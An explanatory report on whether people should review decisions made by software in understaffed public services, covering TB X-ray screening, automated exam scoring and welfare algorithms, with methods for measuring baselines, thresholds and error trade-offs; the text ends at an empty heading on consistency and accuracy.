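# Human oversight or full automation in public services short of staff

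## The choice and the terms needed to make it

Governments and aid programmes use software to make or shape decisions in clinics, schools and welfare offices that have too few trained staff. In tuberculosis screening, for example, a person with a cough comes to a rural clinic that has an X-ray machine but nobody trained to read the images. Software scores the image for signs of tuberculosis and compares the score with a threshold the health programme has chosen. People who score above the threshold go on to further tests, while those below it go home or are examined for something else.

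The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that such software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, but the recommendation is conditional and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline. A clinic that follows it need not show the image to a doctor. Whether a doctor should still see it is a pressing question when the score is low. A high score leads to another test, which can expose a false alarm, but a person with a low score may be sent straight home. The products that the guideline panel reviewed also could not detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis, according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. The person sent home may therefore have tuberculosis that the program missed, or pneumonia, which it was not designed to detect. Somebody has to decide who, if anyone, looks at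 the image first: the nurse on duty, a radiologist in a distant city, or an auditor who checks a sample a month later.

### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces an output that people act on as a decision. Many agencies call their software decision support, meaning that it advises a worker who then decides, and some of it does only that. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is wary of the label. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as automated in effect if the worker accepted the output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises agencies to presume that a system is operating by itself if staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Automation bias is people's underlying tendency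 to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it.

Canada's federal government draws the boundary differently. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, which includes ordinary decision support. But the accompanying *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because it replaces nobody's judgement. That exclusion seems slightly too lenient for an office with no staff to spare, because a clear rule applied to a wrong birth date can still refuse someone a service. It is safer to count fixed rules as well.

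Software of this kind works in several ways, and the differences matter when something goes wrong.

**Fixed rules** apply a formula written in advance. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gives the example of Portugal's online benefit calculators, which let citizens calculate what they are due with the same legal formula the administration uses. Anyone can check the arithmetic. Fixed rules don't need artificial intelligence, but they can still do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare claimants had reported and often sent debt notices based on the discrepancy.

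**Statistical scores** estimate something unknown about a person from data on other people. A proxy means test, common in poorer countries, estimates how poor a household is from characteristics that officials can observe, using a regression formula that a specialist can read. Machine learning finds patterns that no person specified, which often makes it more accurate, but its logic exists only as many learned numerical weights. The X-ray program is an example, as is the engine that scores written answers in STAAR, the Texas school tests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that this engine learned from 3,000 answers that had each gone through two rounds of human scoring.

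A score only becomes a decision once somebody picks a threshold. With a higher threshold, the clinic sends fewer healthy people for unnecessary tests but sends more sick people home. An exclusion error is missing or refusing a person who needs the service or is entitled to it. An inclusion error is giving the service to a person who does not need it or is not entitled to it. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, any threshold will produce at least one of these errors, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision.

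**Language models** are programs trained on large amounts of text that generate text in reply. They can ask a patient questions, comment on an essay or summarise a benefits file. Their output has no obvious threshold to adjust, and the same question may get a different answer on another day. They can also influence a case without recommending anything. The Government of Canada counts it as partial automation when a system summarises a client's information for the officer who determines eligibility. This is right, because an officer who reads only the summary will not know if it left out a medical letter.

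Frota, who works on social protection at the International Labour Office, argues that the remedy people need depends on whether they are contesting a formula or a trained model. Those contesting a formula need to see it, while those contesting a trained model need its error rates, an audit of the data behind it, and sometimes a legal review of whether the agency may use the system at all.

### Degrees of human involvement

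Four phrases describe how involved a person is in the outcome. Three concern the individual case or the running of the system, and the fourth, "in command", concerns whether to have the system at all.

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve or change each output before it takes effect. Utah is piloting software from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine before the software may process that category independently. In Texas, the scoring engine passes an answer to a human scorer when it has low confidence in its score or when the answer is of a type it does not recognise, such as one full of slang.

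The welfare example shows how little "a person in the loop" can mean. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers supervised the algorithm and had the authority to override it, that is, to replace its output with another decision. According to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. To assess this oversight, an auditor would need to know how many categories the advisers changed and how long they had for each file.

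With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The Utah pilot moves towards this arrangement after its opening stage, when doctors review the next 1,000 patients retrospectively, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. By the time of the review, a patient may already have the pills. In Texas, human scorers receive at least a quarter of written answers, and the Texas Education Agency uses their scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period. For welfare, the EDPS gives the example of an eligibility system that alerts an official if income records conflict with what the claimant declared, and hands over the case when necessary. This is selective referral, in which uncertainty, high stakes or a rule determines which cases reach a human. It depends on the system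 recognising the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the EDPS warns that many systems cannot do so reliably.

With a **human out of the loop**, or full automation, the output takes effect without anyone reviewing the individual case. This happens when a low X-ray score sends a patient home unseen, or when an answer in the Texas examination never reaches a human scorer, as could be true of as many as three in four. The Texas scheme therefore has people on the loop for the examination as a whole but nobody in the loop for most of the answers, so a parent and an official could disagree about it even if both described it accurately. In welfare, India's national biometric identity system, Aadhaar, verifies who is claiming a payment. *AI for the Next Generation of Public Services*, by Liang, Sheng and colleagues, describes how failures of that check, especially in the early years and in remote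 communities, delayed or denied benefits.

With a **human in command**, a person or institution decides whether to use the system, where and for what, and can withdraw it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the agreement behind the Utah pilot, bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing treatment plans. Under Canada's directive as it stood in 2024, a department had to assess the likely impact of an automated decision system before using it, including any system for assessing benefit applications. The head of the department had to approve a system at the third of four impact levels before it could operate, and the Treasury Board had to approve one at the fourth.

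In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual but had no power to change how it applied the algorithm, so command stayed with the regulator.

A ministry can be in command of a system that fully automates every case. It can supervise the system closely, publish its error rate and switch it off in an emergency without any official looking at a given claimant's file. People who call for "human oversight" may want officials to supervise the system or to review each case.

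### Why scarcity changes the question

A low-resource setting is a place with too few trained staff to meet the need, whether a poor country or an understaffed part of a rich one. Liang and colleagues mention Papua New Guinea, where telemedicine platforms interpret X-rays and skin conditions in regions with few specialists. Stanford FSI lists a shortage of rural providers among the reasons for the Utah pilot.

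In a well-staffed hospital, the natural comparison is between the software and a specialist. Elsewhere, the alternative to automation may be a service under qualified supervision, a poor service, a long wait, or no service at all. Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on which of these the software would replace. A program that misses one sick patient in ten makes care worse if it displaces a radiologist who misses one in twenty, but improves it if the clinic would otherwise have screened nobody. The WHO panel raised a common case between these two, in which general practitioners and others with no specific training in radiology read the images. The human readers in the studies the panel considered may have been more skilled than that, so the studies may have understated how well software does against the people it would replace.

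The effect of a rule that a person must approve each decision also depends on staffing. The rule adds a check if a qualified person is on site, but if there isn't one, either the service closes or someone who cannot judge the case signs the approval.

Agencies can easily claim that the alternative to automation is no service, so an auditor should ask for evidence. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The scorers were available, and the state chose to employ fewer of them. Saving money can be a good reason to automate, but automated scoring should then be compared with human scoring. Frota observes that the pursuit of efficiency under austerity tends to drive automation in the public sector, which suggests that some shortages of caseworkers are themselves a choice.

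Scarcity can also weaken the case for automation. Rural areas often have incomplete data and unstable connections, which Liang and colleagues warn can make algorithms ineffective. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) ties the value of X-ray software partly to the capacity for confirmatory testing. A high score from the software is of little use in a district with no laboratory to confirm it. An office that lacks the staff to make decisions probably also lacks the staff to hear appeals.

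### Two questions, and the positions people take on them

Measurement can show, at least in principle, whether automation improves consistency and safety over the existing service. Consistency means giving like cases the same decision, whoever handles them and whenever. It is valuable where one caseworker is lenient and the next is harsh, but a consistent decision can still be wrong. When every case passes through one system, a mistake becomes a shared error, repeated in every similar case. Frota reports that Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from support, often because of outdated or misclassified data, such as records of cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap.

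Accuracy figures cannot settle whether oversight is owed even if it does not improve results. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks what makes human intervention legitimate, and whether a person's mere presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. On that definition, a reviewer who improves no decisions is a formality, so the definition assumes an answer without arguing for it. A woman refused a disability benefit by a highly accurate system might still think that somebody should have heard her out.

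The main positions run roughly as follows.

- A person must make or approve every decision that affects someone's rights; Frota holds that prediction may inform a decision on entitlement but must not constitute it.
- Where no qualified reviewer exists, mandatory approval withholds the service, and the state should certify and regulate the system instead.
- Reviewers can make an accurate system's results worse, so a system that does better alone should run alone.
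- Oversight should be proportionate to risk, with heavier checks where the possible harm is greater, which is the line in EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).
- A system that needs frequent human correction is not fit for use, whoever stands behind it; the EDPS holds this view too.

### The order of the steps

Whether there should be a human in the loop depends on facts about the service, the software and the staff, so an official needs those facts before deciding. It is cheaper to collect them before signing a contract.

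1. Measure the service as it runs now, including the waits and the people who never reach it.
2. Test the system alone on local cases. This gives its standalone performance, meaning how well it does when no human changes its outputs.
3. Test it again with the reviewers who would really do the job, and compare the results.
4. Weigh the reasons for oversight that do not rest on accuracy, such as a claimant's interest in an explanation or in having someone to hold responsible.
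5. Check what the law requires, since it may demand a human decision whatever the tests found. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and an early conversation may save the cost of the tests.
6. Design review that the available staff can carry out in the hours they have. That may include an audit sample: cases drawn at random for people to check, in order to estimate the system's error rate.
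7. Introduce the system in stages, and keep both the authority to stop it and some way of serving people on the day it stops.

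## Measuring the service as it runs now

Software has to beat the service people get today, and the ministry's own description is a poor guide to that. A timetable may promise a full day of lessons to a class whose teacher is absent for half the day, and software that falls short of the timetable could still be better than what the pupils have. It is just as easy to underrate a service. An official who assumes without checking that a rural clinic is useless may replace a competent nurse with something worse.

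A baseline needs at least two figures: the share of people in need whom the service reaches, and the share of those it reaches who get the right decision. Office records are a poor source for both, because they leave out everyone who never came and a file seldom contains evidence of the mistake in it. Researchers have therefore had to find other ways to measure them.

### Clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, or one for roughly every 3,300. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9 per 1,000. In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care instead, so patients without a doctor still have a service.

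Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, tried to distinguish deaths caused by poor care from deaths caused by a lack of care. For 61 conditions that health care can treat, they compared death rates among patients in 137 low- and middle-income countries with those in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. After subtracting the deaths that public health measures could have prevented, they counted 8.6 million excess deaths in 2016. They used household surveys of who seeks care to divide this total into about 5.0 million people who had used the health system and received poor care, and 3.6 million who had not used it.

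The division rests on some rough assumptions. The team had no death rates for people who never see a health worker, so it assumed a rate near the upper end for their region. Some of the surveys dated from 2002–03, and where a country had no survey, the team estimated the use of care from factors such as income and female literacy. Poor care was still the larger cause in every alternative calculation the team ran. When it used Chile, China, Costa Rica and Cuba as the standard instead of the rich countries, the figures fell to 3.2 million and 2.4 million.

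The balance also varies by place and disease. In western sub-Saharan Africa, more of these deaths came from not using care. Poor care accounted for 84 per cent of the treatable deaths from cardiovascular disease but only 11 per cent of those from cancer, because so few people with cancer had reached a clinic. Software for cancer screening would therefore have to reach more people to do much good, while software for heart disease would have to improve on the care patients already get.

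Officials can find out how good their local clinics are by sending in trained actors, whom researchers call standardised patients. This is more direct than using national estimates, which can't show this. An actor visits a clinic, describes a set of symptoms, and afterwards records what the provider asked, tested and prescribed. The researchers wrote the case, so they know the right answer. Since every provider sees the same case, the visits measure consistency as well as accuracy.

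Researchers often return to the same providers later with a written test case, or vignette, describing an identical patient and ask what they would do. The difference between the two results is the "know-do gap", a term that *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* traces to Das and colleagues. In the tuberculosis version, the patient has had a cough and fever for two or three weeks, and the provider should order a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or refer the patient. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that use of those two tests was 62 percentage points higher in the written case than with the actor in Delhi, and 47 points higher in China. Providers also gave the actors more unnecessary medicine than they said they would. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* found that village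 and township doctors correctly managed 81 per cent of the written cases but only about 36 per cent of the actors, a gap of 45 points.

Developers often test software against doctors on written cases. For these providers, such a test would greatly overstate the quality of the present service, because it measures what they know rather than what they do. It could also mislead a ministry about the remedy, since a provider who knows that a long cough calls for an X-ray but doesn't order one may have little use for a program that gives the same advice.

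The gap is sometimes narrower. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* covers 150 health extension workers in Ethiopia, of whom 76 per cent knew cough or fast breathing as a sign of pneumonia and 47 per cent asked about it in practice. More workers asked about blood in the stool (43 per cent) than named it in the test (32 per cent), though that difference may be chance. Such comparisons are weaker when the real children have different illnesses from the one in the written test, a limitation that *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia* acknowledges in its own data. Actors posing as patients with the same illness avoid this problem, but they cannot stand in for sick babies.

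More recent figures come from a trial of AI assistance that Agweyu and colleagues ran in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, between April and July 2025. The 4,654 patients whose clinical officers worked without the AI received the ordinary service, and only 2.0 per cent of them had a treatment failure within 14 days. But of 153 adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 36 started treatment, and of 1,578 people at risk of diabetes, 92 had a test. Some of the others may have had good reason to wait, but untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years, so little of it will show within two weeks. An official who looked only at treatment failures would therefore think the service almost faultless. These were also urban clinics with electronic records, and a rural public clinic may well do worse.

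In the same trial, experts also re-checked finished cases by reading the notes of 2,000 consultations and rating whether the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. Re-checking files is cheaper than training actors and works for almost any service. But a file holds only what the worker wrote down, so if nobody asked about a patient's cough, the expert will not know there was one.

### Schools

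Researchers make unannounced visits to schools to measure how much teaching pupils get. Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2017), in *What do teachers know and do?*, used surveys of primary schools in seven African countries that together hold close to 40 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's population. Enumerators picked teachers from the staff roster on a first visit, then came back without warning to check whether they were in school and in class. On average, pupils received two hours and fifty minutes of teaching a day, just over half the scheduled time.

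In a later presentation, *The Lost Human Capital*, the team put absence from the classroom at 44 per cent. The Center for Global Development, probably drawing on much the same surveys, found that 42 per cent of 16,543 teachers were absent from class and 23 per cent were absent from school. Nearly one teacher in five was therefore at school but not in class, and a sign-in sheet would have counted them all as present.

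Published teacher absence rates differ partly because people count different things. UNICEF's *Time to Teach* gives a range of 15 to 45 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa. *Teacher Incentives and Attendance* (Schipper and Rodriguez-Segura, 2022) applied a stricter test in Tanzania and found only 38 per cent of teachers actively teaching in the classroom. An education ministry should decide early whether to count teachers at school, teachers in class or teachers who are teaching, because tutoring software would compete with the last of these.

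It would also be measured against what those teachers know. Bold and colleagues estimate that the average teacher had the knowledge of someone with three and a half years of effective schooling, although the official minimum for teachers was lower secondary education, or about ten years of school.

The Center for Global Development lists illness, official business and trips to collect wages among the reasons for teachers' absence. These reasons belong in the baseline too, since a school whose teachers leave to collect their pay could try paying them digitally before it buys software.

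### Welfare offices

Errors in welfare are harder to measure because somebody first has to establish who is poor. For *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) surveyed household spending in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods before telling anyone there about a cash programme. The government then ran a small one-off transfer, and the team checked the recipients against the survey. In about a third of the neighbourhoods, chosen at random, the government selected recipients with a proxy means test, a formula based on 49 indicators such as the type of roof and whether the family had a motorbike. In another third, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. In the rest, the residents' ranking produced a shortlist, and the government used the formula to make the final selection.

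Overall, the programme got 32 per cent of households wrong, measured against a poverty line of about $2 a day per person. It missed 53 per cent of poor households and paid 20 per cent of the others. Choosing the same number of recipients by lot would have got about 44 per cent wrong, and this comparison is also useful for any other service that rations. The formula alone got 30 per cent wrong. The residents' ranking and the combined method each did about three points worse, a difference that was only marginally statistically significant. Errors in the spending survey may have inflated all these rates.

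An office that cannot afford a survey might count complaints instead. In Indonesia, this would have favoured the residents' meetings, which led to 60 per cent fewer complaints than the formula but were slightly less accurate by the spending measure. Alatas and colleagues think residents had a different idea of poverty. They found, for instance, that communities rated widowed households as poorer than their spending implied. So officials have to decide what counts as a right decision before they measure anything, and claimants may disagree with them.

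The meetings were more accurate than the formula at first but became less accurate as they went on, apparently because people tired. An auditor who re-checks only files from the start of the day could therefore make caseworkers look better than they are. It is safer to draw closed files at random from the whole year and have an experienced caseworker decide each one again without seeing the first decision. Visiting some of the households would catch errors in the files themselves.

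### How much supervision takes place

Many of these services formally have a supervisor. Direct counts of how often the supervisor looks at a case seem to be rare, and the available evidence is indirect. Agweyu and colleagues observe that primary care providers such as clinical officers often face complex decisions without access to senior colleagues. In Tanzania, Schipper and Rodriguez-Segura found better attendance among teachers who were more likely to face a school inspection. This suggests that inspection is far from routine everywhere. It doesn't prove that inspections improve attendance, since inspectors may prefer schools that are easy to reach.

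Indonesia's earlier national cash programme had two layers of human involvement. Enumerators drew up lists with neighbourhood leaders, then surveyed the listed households and applied a formula. The World Bank estimated that 45 per cent of the money went to households that were not poor and that the programme missed 47 per cent of the poor. When people protested about the lists, more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

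The same caution applies to the promise that a person will supervise the new software. If four in ten teachers are out of the classroom at any given time, "teacher-supervised" tutoring will run without a teacher for much of the day.

An official can measure supervision by drawing 100 recent cases at random and checking for evidence that a second person opened each file before the decision took effect. As with Poland's employment advisers, the time spent on each case and the share of cases changed are better evidence of supervision than a signature, particularly if forty signatures were recorded in the same minute.

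### Putting reach and errors together

A service that reaches few people and serves them well is hard to compare with one that reaches many and makes more mistakes. One way to compare them is to calculate each service's net benefit for a hypothetical 1,000 people in need. The net benefit is the number of right decisions minus k times the number of wrong ones, where k is the harm of a wrong decision divided by the good of a right one. People the service doesn't reach count as zero.

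| | Reached | Right | Wrong | Net benefit, k = 0.5 | Net benefit, k = 1 | Net benefit, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing service (right for 60%) | 400 | 240 | 160 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Full automation (right for 55%) | 800 | 440 | 360 | 260 | 80 | −100 |
| Automation with mandatory review (right for 65%) | 500 | 325 | 175 | 237.5 | 150 | 62.5 |

Full automation makes 200 more right decisions and 200 more wrong ones than the existing service, so it is better only if k is below 1. Compared with the reviewed version, it makes 115 more right decisions and 185 more wrong ones, so it is better only if k is below 115/185, or about 0.62. Above 0.62, the reviewed version is the best of the three. But once k passes about 1.86, even the reviewed version does more harm than good, and it would be better to offer nothing until the service improves.

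The result then depends on k, which testing the software cannot determine. If a tuberculosis program misses a patient whom nobody would otherwise have screened, the patient is roughly where they would have been anyway, apart from some false reassurance, so k is small. A wrong debt notice like those Robodebt sent puts a person in a position they would never otherwise have been in, so k may be well above 1. Where a service makes both kinds of error, each should have its own k. Officials should set these values with the people affected before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose values that favour the system they have already bought.

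Small changes in the measurements can also change the answer. If the reviewers could get through 600 cases instead of 500 at the same accuracy, full automation would do better only if k were below 0.33. If the software alone were right in 60 per cent of cases instead of 55, full automation would do better for any k below about 1.07. A difference of five percentage points can therefore reverse the decision, and small samples cannot detect it. When the true accuracy is around 60 per cent, a random sample of 100 cases gives an estimate within about 10 points of it 95 times in 100. A sample of 400 reduces that margin to about 5 points, and a sample of 1,000 to about 3. Cases handled by the same worker tend to resemble each other, so a sample from a few offices needs to be larger.

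### When the baseline is very low

Measuring software against the service people actually get could excuse a poor replacement and remove the pressure to hire staff. Where a clinic treats only one patient in three correctly, a ministry could buy mediocre software, show that it beats the clinic, and stop trying to recruit nurses. This fear is reasonable, since Texas planned to use far fewer temporary scorers once it had an engine to mark the answers. Kruk and colleagues also warn that wider access to poor care is unlikely to improve health. They cite an Indian programme that paid women to give birth in health facilities. It raised facility births among more than 50 million women but did not improve the survival of mothers or newborns, and many of the births took place in centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

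The baseline only shows whether people would be better off than they are now. It doesn't show what standard of service they are owed, or whether it is fair to give poor people a lower standard than rich people. But refusing the software would not provide a nurse, so people with a cough would still go home unscreened.

The better response is to also compare the tutoring software with what the same money would buy if the ministry spent it on people. Schipper and Rodriguez-Segura found that an experimental programme in Tanzania that rewarded early-grade teachers for their pupils' test results improved attendance and teaching. If a programme like that did more good per shilling than tutoring software, the low baseline would be an argument for the programme.

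The worry about hiring is harder to answer, because clearing the queue removes the most visible sign of the staff shortage. A funder can keep some pressure on the ministry to hire by publishing the baseline with its vacancy figures and approving the software for a fixed term. Renewal would then depend on a new measurement and on whether the ministry had filled the posts it said it would.

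## Testing the automated system on its own

Once officials know how well the existing service works, they need to know how well the software works when nobody corrects it. Tuberculosis screening is an example of how to test this, because some programmes already use software in place of a human reader, and a laboratory test can show which people have the disease.

### From an X-ray to a referral

Some software products score X-rays from 0 to 1, and others from 0 to 100. According to a draft WHO specification for manufacturers (2024), the software replaces only the radiologist's reading. A clinic can therefore manage without a radiologist, but it still needs a trained radiographer to take a usable image and look out for implants or other objects that might cause the software to misread the image.

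People who score at or above the threshold give a sputum sample for a molecular test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacteria's genetic material. The score is not the probability that the person is ill. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) covers 52,835 people screened in Uganda in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. Of those who scored 0.9 or more out of 1 and had a valid Xpert result, 24 per cent tested positive, compared with about 3 per cent of those who scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

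Manufacturers supply a default threshold, but a programme can set its own. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe how Médecins Sans Frontières did this in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the software arrived, radiologists on site had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35 per cent, for Xpert testing. The team scored the same 641 images with the software and ranked them. The 224th highest score was about 27 out of 100, so a threshold of 27 would have referred about as many people as the radiologists did. The team started at 25 to catch a few more.

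The laboratory's capacity also limited the choice of threshold. It could take 30 of the software's referrals a day, and the team screened up to 87 people daily, so the software could refer about 35 per cent at most. After two weeks it was referring 37.5 per cent, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, after consulting staff, the team raised it again, to 32. Referrals then fell from about 33 to 25 per cent of those screened, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9 to 4.2 per cent. Some of that drop may be due to chance or to the neighbourhoods the team visited, but a higher threshold misses more cases.

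This method is practical for a programme that cannot afford a research study. But matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't show that the software picked the same people, or the right ones. The Manila team partly guarded against this by also testing anyone with symptoms, whatever their score. It also bought two more testing machines and hired technicians to run them, so the laboratory's limit depended partly on money.

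### What WHO has recommended since 2021

WHO based its 2021 recommendation on independent evaluations of three products. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the evaluators set each product's threshold so that it would find 90 per cent of people with tuberculosis, then compared its accuracy with that of human readers in the same studies. Accuracy varied widely for both software and readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the expert panel saw little difference. This is a good reason to use software where there is no reader, but it doesn't show that software is more accurate than a human reader.

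The panel considered screening and triage separately. Screening looks for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care, and typically fewer than 5 per cent of them have it. Triage sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of risk, and typically 10 to 20 per cent of them have it. The same product may need a different threshold for each use, because disease found through screening is often at an earlier stage and harder to see.

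In June 2025 WHO approved six software products for TB screening after a new round of independent testing. It still excludes children under 15 and tells programmes to confirm a positive result before starting treatment, according to the announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). That August, WHO (2025) updated its accuracy targets for screening tests. According to Sung and colleagues, the new minimum for a high-sensitivity test is to find 90 per cent of ill people and clear 60 per cent of healthy ones. Many earlier studies used targets of 90 and 70 per cent.

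Meeting such a target does not prove that patients benefit. Under WHO's draft specification, health ministries and programme managers are responsible for separate studies of patient benefit.

### What happens to 10,000 people

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the software refers, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 1 per cent of whom have tuberculosis, with software that has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 70 per cent. The software finds 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. It clears 6,930 of the 9,900 healthy people and sends the other 2,970 for a laboratory test. The laboratory therefore has 3,060 samples to test, or 34 for each ill person the software found. At Manila's rate of 30 a day, this would take 102 working days.

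Field results can be worse. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, pooled five community studies in South Africa and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not. To find 90 per cent of those with tuberculosis, the researchers had to lower the threshold from the manufacturer's default of 50 out of 100 to 5. The table applies their results to the same 10,000 people.

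| | Ill people found | Ill people missed | Healthy people sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (sensitivity 90%, specificity 70%) | 90 | 10 | 2,970 |
| South Africa, threshold 5 | 90 | 10 | 5,455 |
| South Africa, default threshold of 50 | 62 | 38 | 1,020 |

Using the software at its default threshold costs less for each patient treated, but it finds fewer of the people who are ill. Scott and colleagues estimated that giving everyone the laboratory test would cost $4,698 for each patient found and started on treatment, while using the software first at its default threshold would cost $2,207. After the researchers allowed for the people the laboratory test itself misses, testing everyone found 65 of the 100 ill people, using the software at a threshold of 5 found 59, and using it at the default found 40. A funder who rewards a low cost per case would therefore give the programme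 a reason to use the default threshold and leave more people undiagnosed.

Nobody checks the software's negative results, since only people with positive results get the laboratory test. In the worked example, the software sends 6,940 people home, 10 of whom have tuberculosis. At one mistake in every 694 people, nurses could go months without hearing of one. Even a random sample of 400 people sent home would more likely than not include none of the 10. To find out how many people the software misses, an official has to pay for a lot of tests on people who are probably well.

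In Uganda, nobody tested the 83 per cent of people who scored below 0.1, so Sung and colleagues had to assume what share of them had tuberculosis. If it was 0.1 per cent, the software's sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 was 89.9 per cent, very close to WHO's target. If it was 0.3 per cent, the estimated rate for the whole country, sensitivity was only 74.5 per cent, well short of the target. Among everyone who scored below 0.1, these rates imply roughly 44 or 132 missed cases, compared with the 382 that the programme found. The lower rate is more plausible, since people with clear X-rays should have less tuberculosis than average. Data from a Ugandan study that offered everyone the laboratory test also support it, but the assumption remains untested in this programme.

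### Whether software reads better than people

In 2021 an evaluation in Dhaka, Bangladesh, compared five AI products with radiologists on 23,954 X-rays, none of which had been used to train the products. Only two of the five reached the target of 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity, although Stop TB Partnership's *The results are in* (2021) announced that artificial intelligence had "by far outperformed experienced human radiologists". Manufacturers have since released new versions, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

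Newer evidence supports a more modest claim, because accuracy varies widely between products. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, tested seven products on 3,901 adults in seven countries who had been coughing for at least two weeks. With each product set to find 90 per cent of the people with tuberculosis, the best cleared 73.5 per cent of those without it and the worst cleared 30.9 per cent. Three products reached the target. A ministry therefore needs evidence about the product and version it is buying, not about "AI for X-rays" in general.

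In the South African data, expert readers who looked for any abnormality found 86 per cent of the people with tuberculosis and cleared 50 per cent of those without it. At about the same sensitivity, the software cleared 54 per cent. The advantage is small, but it may matter a good deal where the alternative is a nurse with no training in radiology. Sung and colleagues had no human readers for comparison, so their study cannot show whether the software reads better than people do.

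Results also depend on who is in the sample. At a sensitivity of about 90 per cent, specificity was roughly 84 per cent in Uganda but 45 per cent in South Africa. The products and populations differed, as did the researchers' rules for whom to count. Sung and colleagues included everyone they screened, most of whom had clear X-rays and were easy to classify. They point out that three earlier studies of a similar version of their product reported specificities of 62 per cent or less. Those studies included only people with valid laboratory results, who mostly had symptoms or abnormal X-rays. An official should use the figure from the study whose participants most resemble the people the clinic will screen.

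### Eye screening and the rest of the service

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. In automated eye screening, a nurse photographs the retina and software decides whether the patient needs a specialist.

Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system of this kind in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system had done about as well as specialists in earlier tests, but in its first six months in the clinics it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly for the photographs. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes.

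Accuracy figures that leave out unreadable images can therefore mislead. If 21 of every 100 patients with eye disease have unreadable images, and the software finds the disease in 90 per cent of the rest, it finds about 71 of the 100. The 21 with unreadable images get help only if they make the journey.

Later Thai results were better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at primary care sites and found that the software detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening disease, compared with 85 per cent for retina specialists. Specificity was almost the same for both.

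Software can also improve a service without reading images any better than people do. In Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 275 patients who needed a referral to get the software's result immediately or to wait several days for a human grader's. About 52 per cent of the first group went to their referral appointment, compared with 40 per cent of the second. The benefit seems to have come from speed, so a human grader on site might have had the same effect. Nearly half of those who got an immediate result still did not go, and more accurate software would not have helped them.

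Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly chose the days on which patients at an eye clinic in Bangladesh could finish their visit without seeing a specialist if the software cleared them. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour on those days, about 40 per cent more than the 1.14 it completed on other days. This is a large gain where specialists are scarce. But the measure would also rise if the software wrongly cleared people, so it is useful only alongside a test of accuracy.

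An early African validation of eye-screening software took place in Zambia, where the software later went into clinical use. Brown and Yamoah (2026) object in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that such studies establish accuracy but don't address whether patients know that software is judging their case or can ask for a person to review it.

### Consistency and accuracy

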